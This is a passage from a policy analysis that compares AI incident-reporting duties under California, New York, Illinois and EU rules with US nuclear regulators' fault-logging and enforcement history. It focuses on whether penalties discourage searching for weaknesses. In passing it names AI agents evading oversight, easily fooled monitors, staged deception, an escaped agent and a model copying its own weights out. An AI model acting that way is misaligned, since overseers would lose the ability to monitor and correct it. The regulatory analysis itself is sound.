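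Under all three laws, the reporting period still does not begin until the developer has learned the facts, even if it should have known about the incident earlier. The closest the laws come to a should-have-known standard is a requirement that large developers publish and follow a safety framework, which must cover, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents. A company that promised to review certain logs every day and stopped would break the law even if it had missed nothing, but a company that had promised very little would not break it by skipping those reviews. In Illinois this requirement does not take effect until 2028.

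The forms require only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and a statement of whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. A company could complete them without telling the agency how it detected the incident or how long detection took, two of the details that Arnold and Llerena wanted about the Hugging Face break-in. The paperwork costs almost nothing compared with the $875,000 reporting cost that ended the search in the earlier worked example.

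All three states exempt incident reports from public records requests, which limits the damage to a developer's reputation. But reporting still carries legal risk. The agencies can pass reports to other parts of government, and Illinois sends them straight to the Attorney General, who can sue for penalties. The laws do not guarantee that a developer's report won't be used as evidence against it, and all its duties under other laws still apply. However, none of the laws lets an agency delay a model's release because of an incident report, and such a delay might harm a developer in a race more than anything else.

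The penalties are small for companies of this size. In the worked example, a developer that hid a finding had a 5% chance of exposure. Hiding would cost it an average of $50,000 at California's maximum fine of $1m, or $150,000 at the $3m maximum for repeat violations elsewhere. Both figures are far below $875,000, so these fines alone wouldn't make the developer stop looking. It would be more likely to keep looking and hide or relabel what it found. The penalty clauses also apply only to large frontier developers, although smaller ones have the same duty to report incidents.

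### Summaries of risk from internal use

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. New York and Illinois impose the same duty, but the agency there must agree to any schedule other than every three months.

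An agency could learn from these summaries about weaknesses that have hurt nobody. A developer that assessed the risk of its coding agents evading oversight, and found that one of its monitors was easy to fool, would have to include that finding if it mattered to the assessment. An extra finding would add perhaps a paragraph to a document the company was already writing, so reporting it would add little to the work of looking for weaknesses.

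The reporting requirement covers "any" assessment, so a developer that carries out none has nothing to summarize. Arnold and Llerena had this gap in mind when they warned about assessments without minimum standards. The framework partly closes it, because a large developer must describe how it assesses risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, and must then do what it described. New York requires a description "in detail" of how the developer handles these risks, while California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" them. In all three states the developer writes its own standard and can lower it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

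Like incident reports, the summaries are confidential. New York may share them with other government bodies, but California's provision on sharing reports mentions only incident reports and reports from employees. New York's confidentiality clause appears to cite the wrong section. It refers to the section on published frameworks, but the duty to send summaries is in the next section. This might make a cautious lawyer less willing to write a frank summary.

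### When a safeguard is weaker than the developer reported

Suppose a developer announces in March that its classifier blocks 95% of dangerous biology requests. In May it discovers that the test set was faulty and the true figure is 60%. If no customer has yet exploited the gap, must the developer notify anyone?

In the three states, the developer has no duty to file a report in May, but the laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the developer manages it. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The March figure would probably qualify, but repeating it in June would not. The statutes leave open whether keeping the March page online counts as repeating the statement.

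The developer must also publish a new transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. The developer would naturally correct the figure there, but the next release may be months away. Because the report makes some test results public, it is closer than incident reporting to the disclosure that Kolt and colleagues worried about. However, the laws let the developer decide how detailed the summary is.

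In California and Illinois, staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents may report to the Attorney General, even before an incident occurs, if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who thought the 60% classifier met that test could tell the state even though the company had no duty to report it, and the company could not lawfully punish her for doing so. New York's act has no such section.

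### The European rules

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. These thresholds are much lower than the American ones, since a single death is enough, but they still require harm.

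The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, specifies what developers should report and when. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act, and Meta declined to sign. When signatories learn that their model was involved in a serious incident, they commit to making a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Cybersecurity breaches include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems.

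The Code's model reports matter more for red-teaming. Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory sends the AI Office a document explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable, including what its safeguards contribute. It must update the document if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. A discovery can therefore trigger an update, but the threshold is fairly high. If a signatory's March report relied on a classifier that blocked 95% of dangerous requests, and the signatory learned in May that the true figure was 60%, it would very likely have to update the report.

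A developer can influence how often this happens through how it writes the original justification. If the justification rests on several overlapping safeguards, the failure of one may not undermine it. Overlapping safeguards are also good engineering, so it would be hard to tell whether a company had built them or overstated what it had.

Potential fines are also larger in Europe, where the Commission can fine a provider under the Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is greater. For a company with $20bn in revenue, the maximum is $600m, and a 5% chance of paying it would cost an average of $30m. Actual fines would probably be far smaller, and the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act itself, because the Code is voluntary. But in the worked example, even a fine a tenth of the maximum would make hiding a finding unattractive. A developer that also found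 reporting too costly would then do better not to search for weaknesses, though the Act limits this option by requiring providers to carry out adversarial testing.

### The five specimen findings under each duty

The state laws share one column per duty because their definitions match. The last column applies only to companies that have signed the Code.

| Finding | State incident reports | State internal-use summaries | EU serious-incident reports | EU model-report updates |
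|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patched jailbreak | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable |
| Biology jailbreak in a released model | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Reportable if it undermines the case for release, which is likely |
| Monitor outage | Not reportable | Not reportable | Not reportable | Unclear |
| Staged deception | Not reportable | Unclear | Not reportable | Unclear |
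| Escaped agent | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The developer fixed the jailbreak before release, so the finding never contradicted anything it had told the AI Office about a model on the market. The monitor outage is harder to classify. If the model report relied on the monitor to catch misuse, a three-week gap might undermine the report's justification, but a company that had already restored the monitor could argue that the justification held again by the time anyone checked.

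Because of the evaluation exception, the staged deception does not require a state incident report. The result could still appear in an internal-use summary if the developer used it to assess whether its own agents might evade oversight. The developer might also have to update its model report if the earlier version had described the model as unlikely to deceive.

The escaped agent is the most serious of the five, and whether it must be reported is uncertain in every column. In the states, it depends on the contested fourth definition. In Europe, it depends on how serious the breach was and whether the Act covered the model. The Act's duties apply to models on the European market, and an internal test may involve a model the company has never sold.

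### Few duties begin with discovery

Only a few rules can create a duty simply because a developer discovers a weakness. The clearest is the Code's commitment to update model reports. The state rule on deception comes close, because a developer may know of the incident only from its own logs. The internal-use summaries also include whatever an assessment finds. Ordinary red-teaming for jailbreaks produces most of the findings but triggers no state incident reports, so cutting back on it would not help a developer avoid them. Current American law can therefore discourage developers only slightly, and mainly from monitoring.

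New York's reporting requirements could change without a new statute. The New York State Senate authorized a new office to consider additional requirements if they would help safety and transparency. The office could use that power to ask for more detail after incidents, or conceivably for reports of serious weaknesses.

Federal law could also replace the state reporting duties, though Congress had passed nothing similar when Pritzker signed the Illinois law. All three states' laws allow developers to follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead, if it is at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. A federal rule limited to mass harm would leave developers' duties much as they are.

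Arnold and Llerena want broader duties to report unexpected information, advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and events that demonstrate failures of safety or security. The biology jailbreak and the monitor outage would probably qualify, and a developer would usually discover either one only by looking for it. Arnold and Llerena suggest lighter and less urgent reports for most such cases.

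## How do US nuclear plants log many faults and report few?

Few AI rules require developers to report a weakness before it causes an incident. American nuclear plants have had to do so for decades, and staff at a typical plant still record thousands of faults a year. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses the plants, requires them to log almost every fault internally but to report only the serious ones, and its inspectors can read the log.

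### The internal log

Criterion XVI of the NRC's quality assurance rules (Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50) requires a plant's owner to promptly identify and correct anything that harms quality, such as a malfunction or a defective part. If the problem is significant, the owner must also find the cause, prevent a repeat and inform its own management. The criterion does not require the owner to report any of these problems to the NRC.

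Plants meet the requirement with a corrective action program, an internal system for recording, ranking and fixing every problem that staff notice. Suppose a technician sees oil under a pump. She logs it, an operator decides whether the pump could still work in an emergency, and a group of managers ranks the problem. A slow drip might get a repair date next month. If the leak came from a badly made type of seal that the plant had fitted to a dozen pumps, engineers would look for the cause and check the other eleven.

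Most entries concern small things, such as a mislabeled valve or a confusing procedure. Plants differ in what they log, but a plant typically logs several thousand entries a year, so one more attracts little attention. An entry therefore adds almost nothing to R, the burden of a report in the earlier worked example.

Criterion XVI also covers problems that the owner should have found. An owner that overlooks an obvious fault for months can break the rule even if it knew of nothing to report. The American AI laws have no direct equivalent.

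### Which faults a plant must report

Under 10 CFR 50.72, a plant must phone the NRC within one hour of declaring an emergency and within four or eight hours of certain less urgent events. Under 10 CFR 50.73, it must send a licensee event report, usually within 60 days of discovering the event. Under NUREG-1022, the NRC's guidance on both rules, a plant can withdraw a phone notification if later analysis shows it didn't have to call, so it risks little by calling early.

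Many reportable events are obvious, such as an emergency shutdown. But a plant must also file a licensee event report about some conditions that have not yet led to any event:

1. A main barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the reactor's pressure vessel, has seriously deteriorated.
2. The plant is in a state that its safety analysis did not cover and that makes it significantly less safe.
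3. A fault could have prevented a safety system from shutting down the reactor, cooling it or limiting a release.
4. One cause has disabled two independent pieces of equipment that should back each other up.
5. The plant has operated outside its technical specifications, the limits and conditions attached to its license.

Suppose a plant has two emergency cooling pumps and needs only one in an accident. During a scheduled test, pump A fails and pump B works. The license allows 72 hours to repair A, and the plant takes 20. Staff log the failure, but the plant normally doesn't have to file a licensee event report. If staff instead discover that the wrong grease had disabled both pumps, the plant must report it, even though it had never needed either one.

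The plant must also report if pump A had been broken for ten days before the test, because the plant unknowingly exceeded the 72-hour limit. Staff often can't tell when a pump broke. NUREG-1022 lets them assume it broke at the time of the test unless they have firm evidence that it broke earlier. Without this assumption, plants would have to report many more failed tests. But the assumption also gives a plant a reason not to look hard for evidence of when a fault began.

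A plant may also have to report a problem found only on paper. For example, it must tell the NRC if an engineer rereading an old calculation discovers that an earthquake would have disabled the whole emergency cooling system. The requirement covers conditions that existed at any time in the three years before they were discovered.

These rules combine a discovery trigger with a high reporting threshold. Under a similar rule for AI, a developer could log the patched jailbreak, the first of the five specimen findings, without reporting it. The developer would probably have to report the three-week monitor outage if nothing else could have caught the same misuse, but would only have to log it if a second monitor was working.

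Each reactor averages only a few licensee event reports a year, and phone calls to the NRC are also rare. *NRC Renews Nuclear Event Reporting Forms, Business as Usual*, PolicyRisk's summary of a 2026 notice, gives an estimate of 563 responses a year on the NRC's worksheets for phone notifications, including those from fuel factories, research reactors and other users of radioactive material. Even if all 563 came from the roughly 95 operating power reactors, each would average about six a year. A plant that made 6,000 log entries and six reports in a year would be reporting one fault in a thousand.

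The reports are much more detailed than the state forms for AI incidents. A plant has to explain what caused the problem, how staff discovered it, what the consequences could have been and how it will prevent a repeat. The NRC publishes the reports, but a single one probably does little damage to a plant's reputation because every plant files them.

Under its Enforcement Policy, the NRC (2025) normally does not cite a plant for failing to report a problem it was unaware of, but it normally does cite a plant that knew the facts and didn't realize it had to report them. This makes reclassification riskier, because the NRC doesn't have to prove that the plant acted in bad faith. A plant that never looked for a problem still has a defense against a charge of failing to report it, so the NRC needs other ways to make plants look.

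### Tests, inspectors and staff who speak up

Much safety equipment sits idle, so a fault may not show until someone tries to run it. Technical specifications therefore require regular surveillance tests, such as starting each emergency diesel generator about once a month. A plant can't simply cancel a test to avoid a bad result, because missing a test can itself breach the plant's license.

The NRC also stations resident inspectors at every operating plant. They walk around the equipment and routinely screen new entries in the corrective action program, which other inspectors periodically review as a whole. An inspector who finds a valve in the wrong position can check whether anyone logged it. If the log shows that one pump has failed four times and managers ranked each failure as trivial, she can ask why. A manager who wants to hide a fault also has to keep it out of the system the plant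 uses to arrange repairs.

Another NRC regulation, 10 CFR 50.7, bars employers from punishing staff who raise safety concerns. The NRC counts a poor appraisal, a missed routine pay raise or a transfer to a less prestigious job as punishment. When it judges an employer's efforts to correct a violation, it considers whether the employer compensated the person and improved the wider climate for raising concerns. An AI red-teamer whose manager ends a search early usually has no specific violation to complain about, unlike a technician whose manager tells her to skip a monthly test.

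A plant may still miss faults that its scheduled tests don't cover. A monthly start shows that a generator runs, but may not show whether it could carry its full load on a hot day with a clogged filter. Somebody has to decide to investigate that, and the investigation may reveal that the plant has been breaking a rule for years. The NRC's enforcement policy affects how much the plant's operator has to fear from such a discovery.

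### Minor and non-cited violations

The NRC sorts violations that are more than minor into four severity levels, from Level I, the worst, to Level IV, which covers violations with little or no potential effect on safety. Plants must also correct minor violations, but the NRC normally takes no action over them and leaves them out of its inspection reports.

At power reactors, the agency instead rates most inspection findings by color, from green (very low significance) up through white and yellow to red. It normally treats Level IV violations and those linked to green findings as non-cited violations, which it describes briefly in an inspection report without requiring a written reply.

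A plant can receive this treatment only if the NRC has inspected its corrective action program and judged it adequate. The plant must also enter the violation in the program and restore compliance within a reasonable time. Willful violations usually don't qualify. It normally doesn't matter whether the plant or an inspector found the problem.

Other licensees can receive a non-cited violation only if they find the problem themselves and correct it or commit to correcting it. If an inspector finds it, the NRC normally issues a notice of violation, which usually requires a written explanation of the cause and the remedy. A small company without an approved program therefore has a reason to find each problem first, whereas a power plant has a reason to maintain a good program but gains little from finding a particular minor fault before an inspector does.

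One exception is a repeat violation that the NRC rates by severity level and that better corrective action would have prevented. The plant can still receive a non-cited violation if it found the repeat itself, but not if the NRC found it.

Plants can also avoid punishment for information that turns out to be wrong. If a statement was accurate when made but new information later contradicts it, the NRC normally won't issue a citation if the plant corrects it when the new information becomes available. If the statement was wrong from the start, the plant generally avoids enforcement by correcting it promptly, before the NRC relies on it or questions it. Once the NRC has done either, it normally takes some action even if the plant corrects the statement.

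The AI developer in the earlier example, which announced a 95% block rate and later measured 60%, could fall on either side of this line. Its test set was faulty from the start, so under the NRC's approach much would depend on whether the regulator had relied on the first figure. A developer that expected to use the exemption would have a reason to recheck its figures early.

### How the NRC sets a fine

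The NRC considers civil penalties for violations at Levels I to III. It normally does not impose them for findings it rates by color, unless the violation had actual consequences, such as a release of radioactive material above the legal limits. Power plants therefore face fines mainly for violations that have such consequences, are willful, or obstruct the NRC's oversight, for example by failing to file a required report.

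For a power reactor, the base penalty is $360,000 at Level I, $288,000 at Level II and $180,000 at Level III. Before deciding whether to impose the penalty, the NRC always considers whether the plant corrected the problem promptly and thoroughly, and may also consider whether the plant deserves credit for identifying it.

Suppose a technician must check several rooms for fire hazards every few hours but has been signing the sheets without going. The NRC rates this as a willful Level III violation.

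In one version, the plant's auditors compare the sheets with electronic door records and discover the missing visits. The plant found the problem before a fire revealed it, so it receives credit for identification. It pays nothing if it disciplines the technician, checks everyone else's sheets and starts regularly comparing them with the door records, but it pays $180,000 if it only disciplines the technician.

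In another version, a resident inspector makes the comparison first. The NRC then considers whether the plant should have found the problem sooner. The plant probably should have, since the door records were on its own computers, so it gets no credit for identification. It pays $180,000 if it corrects the problem thoroughly and $360,000 if it doesn't.

| Who found the missing visits | Penalty after a prompt and thorough correction | Penalty after a poor correction |
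|---|---|---|
| The plant | None | $180,000 |
| The NRC, and the plant should have found them sooner | $180,000 | $360,000 |
| The NRC, but the plant couldn't reasonably have found them sooner | None | $180,000 |

These are the normal outcomes, and the NRC can raise or lower a penalty to fit the circumstances. For many Level III violations, it also does not consider who found the problem. If the violation was not willful and the plant has had no serious enforcement action in the past two years or two inspections, whichever is longer, the NRC considers only the correction. A plant that corrected the problem well would then pay nothing, even if an inspector had found it.

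When an event reveals a problem, the NRC considers how easy the problem was to spot, whether the plant had missed earlier warnings, and whether the plant was "looking for the problem." If a pump breaks during a surveillance test, the plant should normally receive credit, because the test was an attempt to find such faults. A plant would have a weaker case if the pump broke in an emergency after staff had ignored several alarms.

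The NRC won't investigate whether a plant deserves credit, so the plant has to supply the evidence, and good records of past searches can save it money. Pfaff and Sanchirico similarly propose penalizing a company less when its own documents show that it investigated. Their extra penalty for problems that are obvious and cheap to fix also resembles the NRC's question about whether a plant should have found a fault sooner.

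### How much the credit is worth

In the example of the missing visits, the credit saves the plant $180,000 if an inspector would otherwise have found the problem. If inspectors would find it one time in five, the credit is worth $36,000 on average, which may be less than a thorough audit costs.

The NRC also rarely takes serious enforcement action. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the agency took 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024. These cover individuals and every kind of licensee, not just power plants, and many carry no fine.

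Repairs and shutdowns can cost a plant much more than a fine. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour earns $960,000 a day, more than five times the base penalty for a Level III violation. If staff discover that a safety system doesn't work and can't fix it within the time the license allows, they may have to shut the reactor down. Such a shutdown resembles the delayed release that an AI developer might fear, although a plant that ignores a fault also risks a longer shutdown later.

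A serious finding can also bring extra inspections. A finding's color rating depends mainly on the risk, so a plant that finds its own fault normally gets no better rating, though the NRC can make allowances for old design faults. After a long shutdown for poor performance, the NRC may also waive penalties for some earlier violations that the plant finds in a comprehensive search. Such a plant has already lost its electricity sales, so it has less to lose by searching.

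The NRC can fine a plant separately for each day that a violation of Level III or more severe continues, if the plant knew about it and had a clear chance to correct it. Ten days at $180,000 a day would cost $1.8m, although the agency sets the daily amount case by case. This gives plants a strong reason to fix what they find. It might also make a manager reluctant to investigate a suspected fault that would be expensive to fix, unless tests or inspectors were likely to reveal it anyway.

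### What the 2026 proposals would change

In May 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The resulting proposals would affect what plants report and how closely the agency watches them.

A September 2026 proposal would update the requirements for reporting nonemergency events at existing and new nuclear plants, clarify the rules on reporting defects, and reduce routine reporting and recordkeeping (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). In 2018, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to abolish the phone calls about nonemergency events, partly because plants already keep resident inspectors informed. If the NRC ended the calls but kept licensee event reports, it would mainly learn about weaknesses later, rather than learn less about them.

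The September proposal is due to become final on March 31, 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026). The NRC has also proposed changes to security rules, including those on event notifications (Nuclear News, *NRC proposes security regulation changes*, 2026). Those changes are due in January 2027.

New plants may also get an alternative to Appendix B, the part of the regulations that contains Criterion XVI. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a voluntary Appendix T, under which quality requirements would vary with the safety importance of the equipment. Appendix B would remain for everyone else, and most existing plants would probably keep their corrective action programs as they are. For plants that chose Appendix T, the effect on those programs would depend largely on whether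 the final version still required plants to identify and correct faults promptly, including faults in less important equipment.

Inspections may change more. In February 2026, NRC staff recommended cutting the standard inspection program at a typical reactor by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, according to Nuclear News' *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls* (2026). The cuts would affect reviews of how plants identify and resolve problems, which help the NRC decide whether a plant's corrective action program is good enough to qualify it for non-cited violations. If the NRC cut these reviews heavily, it would be relying on the programs while knowing less about them. Plants would also have less reason to find a fault first, because inspectors would be less likely to find it.

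The staff also want to change the threshold between minor and more serious issues, so that decisions are more consistent and enforcement better matches actual safety effects. If they raised it, inspection reports would omit more faults. Plants would have one less reason to fear finding faults, but the public would see less of what inspectors found.

In 2025, the commissioners were considering a separate revision of the Enforcement Policy. In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-24-0009* (2025), Crowell approved the draft and noted that the agency would treat a willful violation very differently from one that a licensee discovered in good faith. Under the draft, the agency would still normally not cite plants for failing to report conditions they didn't know about. Crowell also asked staff to get the commissioners' approval before making any further changes to the policy in response to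 the executive order.

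## Did nuclear operators look less hard or define faults away?

Around 1990, owners of American nuclear plants faced a choice much like the AI developer's in the worked example. Scheduled tests showed that their pumps started, but not that the pumps were big enough for an accident. A plant could pay engineers to recheck its old designs, but the NRC did not insist on this, and the engineers might find a 20-year-old violation that the plant would have to report.

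Inspectors had already found problems in the mid to late 1980s, when they examined whole safety systems in depth. Some plants had lost track of their design basis, meaning the functions that equipment must perform and the values it must achieve, such as a minimum flow of cooling water. Some had altered equipment without understanding its design basis.

### Leniency for old design faults

In the early 1990s, the agency began waiving penalties for old faults that plants went looking for. The Enforcement Policy of the NRC (1995) sets out the terms. Suppose an engineer redoes a calculation from 1972 and finds that the plant's backup batteries would run down too soon in an accident. The NRC could waive the fine for a violation at Severity Level II or III if three things were true:

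1. The plant found the fault through a voluntary effort.
2. It corrected the fault within a reasonable time and looked for others with the same cause.
3. Routine tests and quality checks would probably not have found it.

The NRC could also decline to issue a notice of violation if the fault was unrelated to how the plant was currently run, which normally meant that it was at least three years old, and if the plant had not missed an earlier warning. The stated purpose was to reward plants for finding subtle faults before the degraded equipment was needed. The waiver did not cover failures to make a required report, and the NRC normally took separate action over those.

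The waiver offered was worth less than it sounds, because under the ordinary penalty rules of 1995 a plant that found a fault and fixed it well usually paid no fine anyway. The base fines were also only $80,000 at Level II and $50,000 at Level III. The waiver mainly added certainty and, for the oldest faults, spared the plant a citation. The NRC's current policy still has a section on old design issues.

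### Did operators hold back?

The agency's staff plainly thought that penalties might discourage plants from identifying problems. In the NRC's *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1996), a letter, they recalled expecting the waiver to encourage plants to identify old problems voluntarily. Evidence that penalties had actually discouraged plants is harder to find.

Many plants did start programs to recover their design information, and in 1990 their trade body, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council (NUMARC), wrote guidelines for these programs. The guidelines emphasized collecting existing documents rather than redoing missing calculations, which limited what a program could find. A plant that collects its documents may learn that it has lost the calculation for a pump, but it has to redo the calculation to learn that the pump is too small, which it might have to report.

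NRC staff wanted plants to redo the most important missing calculations, and asked NUMARC to consider turning the programs into a formal industry initiative. NUMARC declined because most of its members were already running or considering programs, but it passed on the NRC's comments for voluntary use. This looks like plants searching less, but redoing calculations is expensive, and a plant with nothing to fear from a report might have made the same choice to save money.

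In March 1993, the agency proposed asking every plant, again on a voluntary basis, to describe its program and schedule or explain why it had none. All but one of the commenters thought the request unnecessary. NUMARC argued that it would harm the design work already under way and that a focus on schedules would undermine plants' ability to manage that work. NUMARC was warning that oversight could make the search worse, but it was objecting to having to describe the search. In these comments, it did not address having to report what the search found.

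The staff dropped the request that October. They had also been cutting back on large design inspections, partly because a 1991 survey had found the inspections burdensome and partly because the staff trusted the industry's efforts. By October 1996, the NRC had concluded that those efforts "have not been effective in all cases." It now required every plant to explain, under oath and within 120 days, why it believed its equipment matched its design basis and, if it had no review program, why not.

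### Millstone

The NRC changed its mind because of Millstone, a plant with three reactors in Connecticut. In October 1993, its operator, Northeast Utilities, reported that one reactor had been outside its design basis during refueling. The question was how much of the reactor's hot fuel workers had moved into the storage pool, and whether this matched the analyses the company had given the NRC. The company did not submit a fuller account, showing how many times it had refueled this way, until December 1995. By then, petitioners including George Galatis, one of the company's engineers, had asked the NRC to step in.

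Thompson (1997), in *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2*, summarized the company's explanation. Millstone's final safety analysis report, which described the plant that the NRC had agreed to license, contained errors and omissions. Even if staff had followed the update procedure exactly, the safety analysis report would not have stayed accurate. Staff also didn't fully understand how the plant's licensing and design documents related to each other.

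Such a plant can't easily find its own departures, because it has nothing reliable to compare itself with. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if it had never written down what a monitor was supposed to catch.

Fear of punishment does not seem to explain what happened at Millstone. *Safety by Intent*, a commentary by the Union of Concerned Scientists (UCS), which has campaigned on nuclear safety for decades, quotes the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. The GAO concluded that the NRC had not enforced its rules aggressively enough to make the owners fix long-standing problems on time, and that the plants' condition had worsened as a result. In the terms of the worked example, failing to find or fix a fault cost the company too little.

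The agency then checked how other plants handled their fuel and whether the plants matched their safety analysis reports. Thompson reported that a number of plants had many discrepancies in their documents, but the large majority had little importance for safety. Inspections of Northeast Utilities' plants did find significant problems, and confirmed some that the company and the NRC had already identified.

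### Two years to come forward

The NRC's *Policy and Procedure for Enforcement Actions; Departures From FSAR*, published on October 18, 1996, combined a temporary offer with a threat. A plant does not need to ask the NRC before changing what its final safety analysis report (FSAR) describes, provided it first checks whether the change raises an "unreviewed safety question," roughly a risk the agency has not assessed.

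The policy also made it clearer to plants how the NRC graded skipped checks. As before, skipping a check was a Level III violation if ruling out an unreviewed safety question would have taken an extensive evaluation, even if a later evaluation showed that the change was harmless. A plant that reviewed its past changes could therefore find serious violations that had endangered nobody, but the NRC counted a failure to check something like a relocated sewer line as minor.

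For two years, the NRC would normally take no action over departures, up to Level II, that a plant found through a voluntary effort. That effort could be a formal program or an employee asking a good question. The plant had to correct the fault, look for others with the same cause, and describe its effort in a public document. The NRC might extend the leniency to a fault its own inspectors found, if the plant's program would probably have found it within the two years, so a plant didn't have to find every fault before the inspectors did.

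A plant lost the leniency if:

- it found the fault only because of an event or a required test;
- it had known about the fault and left it alone;
- the violation was willful;
- it corrected the problem too narrowly; or
- it failed to make a report that the discovery required.

The agency also classed some failures to report as Level III violations in themselves, including failure to report an unreviewed safety question. A plant that found a reportable fault and fixed it without reporting it could not claim the leniency.

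Fines would rise after two years. In the notice's example, a single Level III violation that lasted more than a day could bring a fine of $220,000 if the NRC found it, or $110,000 if the plant found it but did not qualify for leniency.

Suppose that inspectors would find such a violation one time in five. A plant that doesn't look then pays an average of $44,000, a fifth of the full $220,000 fine. A plant that looks pays nothing if it qualifies for leniency, but could pay the halved fine of $110,000 if it doesn't. The halved fine alone is therefore no reason to search. The incentive to search depended on plants trusting that they would qualify, or on inspectors becoming much more likely to find the faults.

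### Inspectors go and look

The NRC made discovery more likely by sending out teams that included design specialists from two engineering firms, Stone & Webster and Sargent & Lundy. The budget was $4.5m a year for 12 inspections, or $375,000 each. Callan (1997), in *Integration and Evaluation of Results From Recent Lessons-Learned Reviews*, reported that the teams had completed nine inspections by September 1997 and found significant numbers of discrepancies in each.

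The results show that routine tests and ordinary inspections had missed a great deal. They are not a fair test of whether plants had responded to the offer, since plants had until October 1998 to finish their programs. They may also overstate how many faults a typical plant had, because managers chose the sites partly based on the plants' sworn answers.

*Strategy Needed to Develop A Risk-Informed Safety Approach*, the GAO's testimony to Congress in early 1999, gave the final tally. Inspections of 26 plants had confirmed that some lacked accurate design documents and that the NRC could not be sure their safety systems would always work as intended. Five plants had faced serious enforcement action from the NRC: D.C. Cook, Perry, Robinson, Three Mile Island and Vermont Yankee.

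The owner of D.C. Cook, in Michigan, shut the plant down because of what the inspectors found, and its two reactors did not restart until 2000. The NRC concluded that the industry had no serious safety problems and planned no more of these inspections. The NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, disagreed, pointing to the five plants and to design problems that other inspections had found at Crystal River 3, Millstone, Haddam Neck and Maine Yankee.

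D.C. Cook also shows why waiving fines may have mattered little. A large reactor loses nearly $1m in electricity sales each day it is shut down, more than four times the largest fine in the 1996 example. Under the NRC's guidance at the time, a plant that found a fault involving an unreviewed safety question could not restart after any shutdown, even an unplanned one, until the agency had approved a solution. Looking for faults could therefore lose a plant millions of dollars even if it avoided every fine.

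When the NRC asked for comments in 1997 on its wider guidance about plant changes, 33 utilities responded. Among those who commented on how to handle faults already found, the restart rule was one of the two main concerns. Utilities also complained that the guidance would divert money to trivial matters and hinder design improvements. Callan's summary of the objections includes no warning that utilities would search less for faults.

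Callan proposed to let plants restart if all necessary equipment worked and they met their technical specifications. He wrote that the search for discrepancies had drawn too much attention, from both the NRC and the plants, to problems that didn't deserve it. He also thought the agency had punished some plants heavily for violations with little effect on safety, and planned to reduce the severity of such cases until it could change the policy. Both changes would have made finding a fault less burdensome for a plant, although his stated aim was to focus on the faults that mattered.

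### What the counts show

The number of design faults that plants reported is the best indication of how hard they were looking. The NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) covers licensee event reports from 1985 to 1997, when a plant had to report any condition outside its design basis. Its summary gives no separate figure for 1990 to 1994, but the total of just over 3,100 reports implies an average of about 200 a year.

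| Years | Design faults reported per year | What the NRC was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–87 | 155 to 184 | Began in-depth inspections of safety systems widely in 1987 |
| 1988–89 | About 250 | Continued those inspections |
| 1990–94 | About 200 | Cut back design inspections and began waiving fines for old design faults |
| 1995 | 194 | Began investigating Millstone |
| 1996 | 377 | Surveyed and inspected plants; made the two-year offer in October |
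| 1997 | 563 | Sent in special design teams and reviewed plants' sworn answers |

In 70% of the 1997 cases, or about 390 reports, a contributing cause was a design error dating from when the plant was first licensed. That is twice the number of design faults of every kind that plants reported in 1995. Most of those errors must have been there in 1995 too, so the increase was not due to plants suddenly deteriorating. Plants had either not found the errors by then or not reported them.

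The timing suggests inspectors made more difference than leniency. Reports fell in the early 1990s, when the NRC was waiving fines but inspecting designs less. They nearly doubled in 1996, although the two-year offer applied only to the last ten weeks of that year. The offer may have contributed to the further rise in 1997, but so may the sworn answers and special inspections. The staff who did the study linked the increases to inspections, surveys of plants and plants' own reviews in response to the NRC's attention, but not to leniency.

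These figures are rough. Staff counted the 1997 cases by reading every report, while the longer trend came from automated database searches, so part of the last jump may reflect the change in method. Six of the 110 reactors, including Crystal River 3 and one at Millstone, accounted for 28% of the 1997 cases. The NRC sends more inspectors to plants it already suspects, so a high number of reports at a heavily inspected plant doesn't prove that the inspections produced them.

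The NRC offered the waiver to every plant at once, in the same month as it demanded their sworn answers. To separate the effect of leniency from the effect of inspections, it would have had to offer the waiver to some plants and not to similar ones. The agency acted on the belief that penalties discourage plants from looking for faults, but never measured whether they do.

The study also found that more searching mostly turned up lesser faults. As the number of reports grew between 1990 and 1997, the share describing something that could have been a step toward reactor damage steadily fell. The NRC often lowered its engineering ratings for plants that received more engineering inspections. Waiving fines did not prevent these lower ratings, which a manager might well have wanted to avoid.

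### A higher reporting threshold

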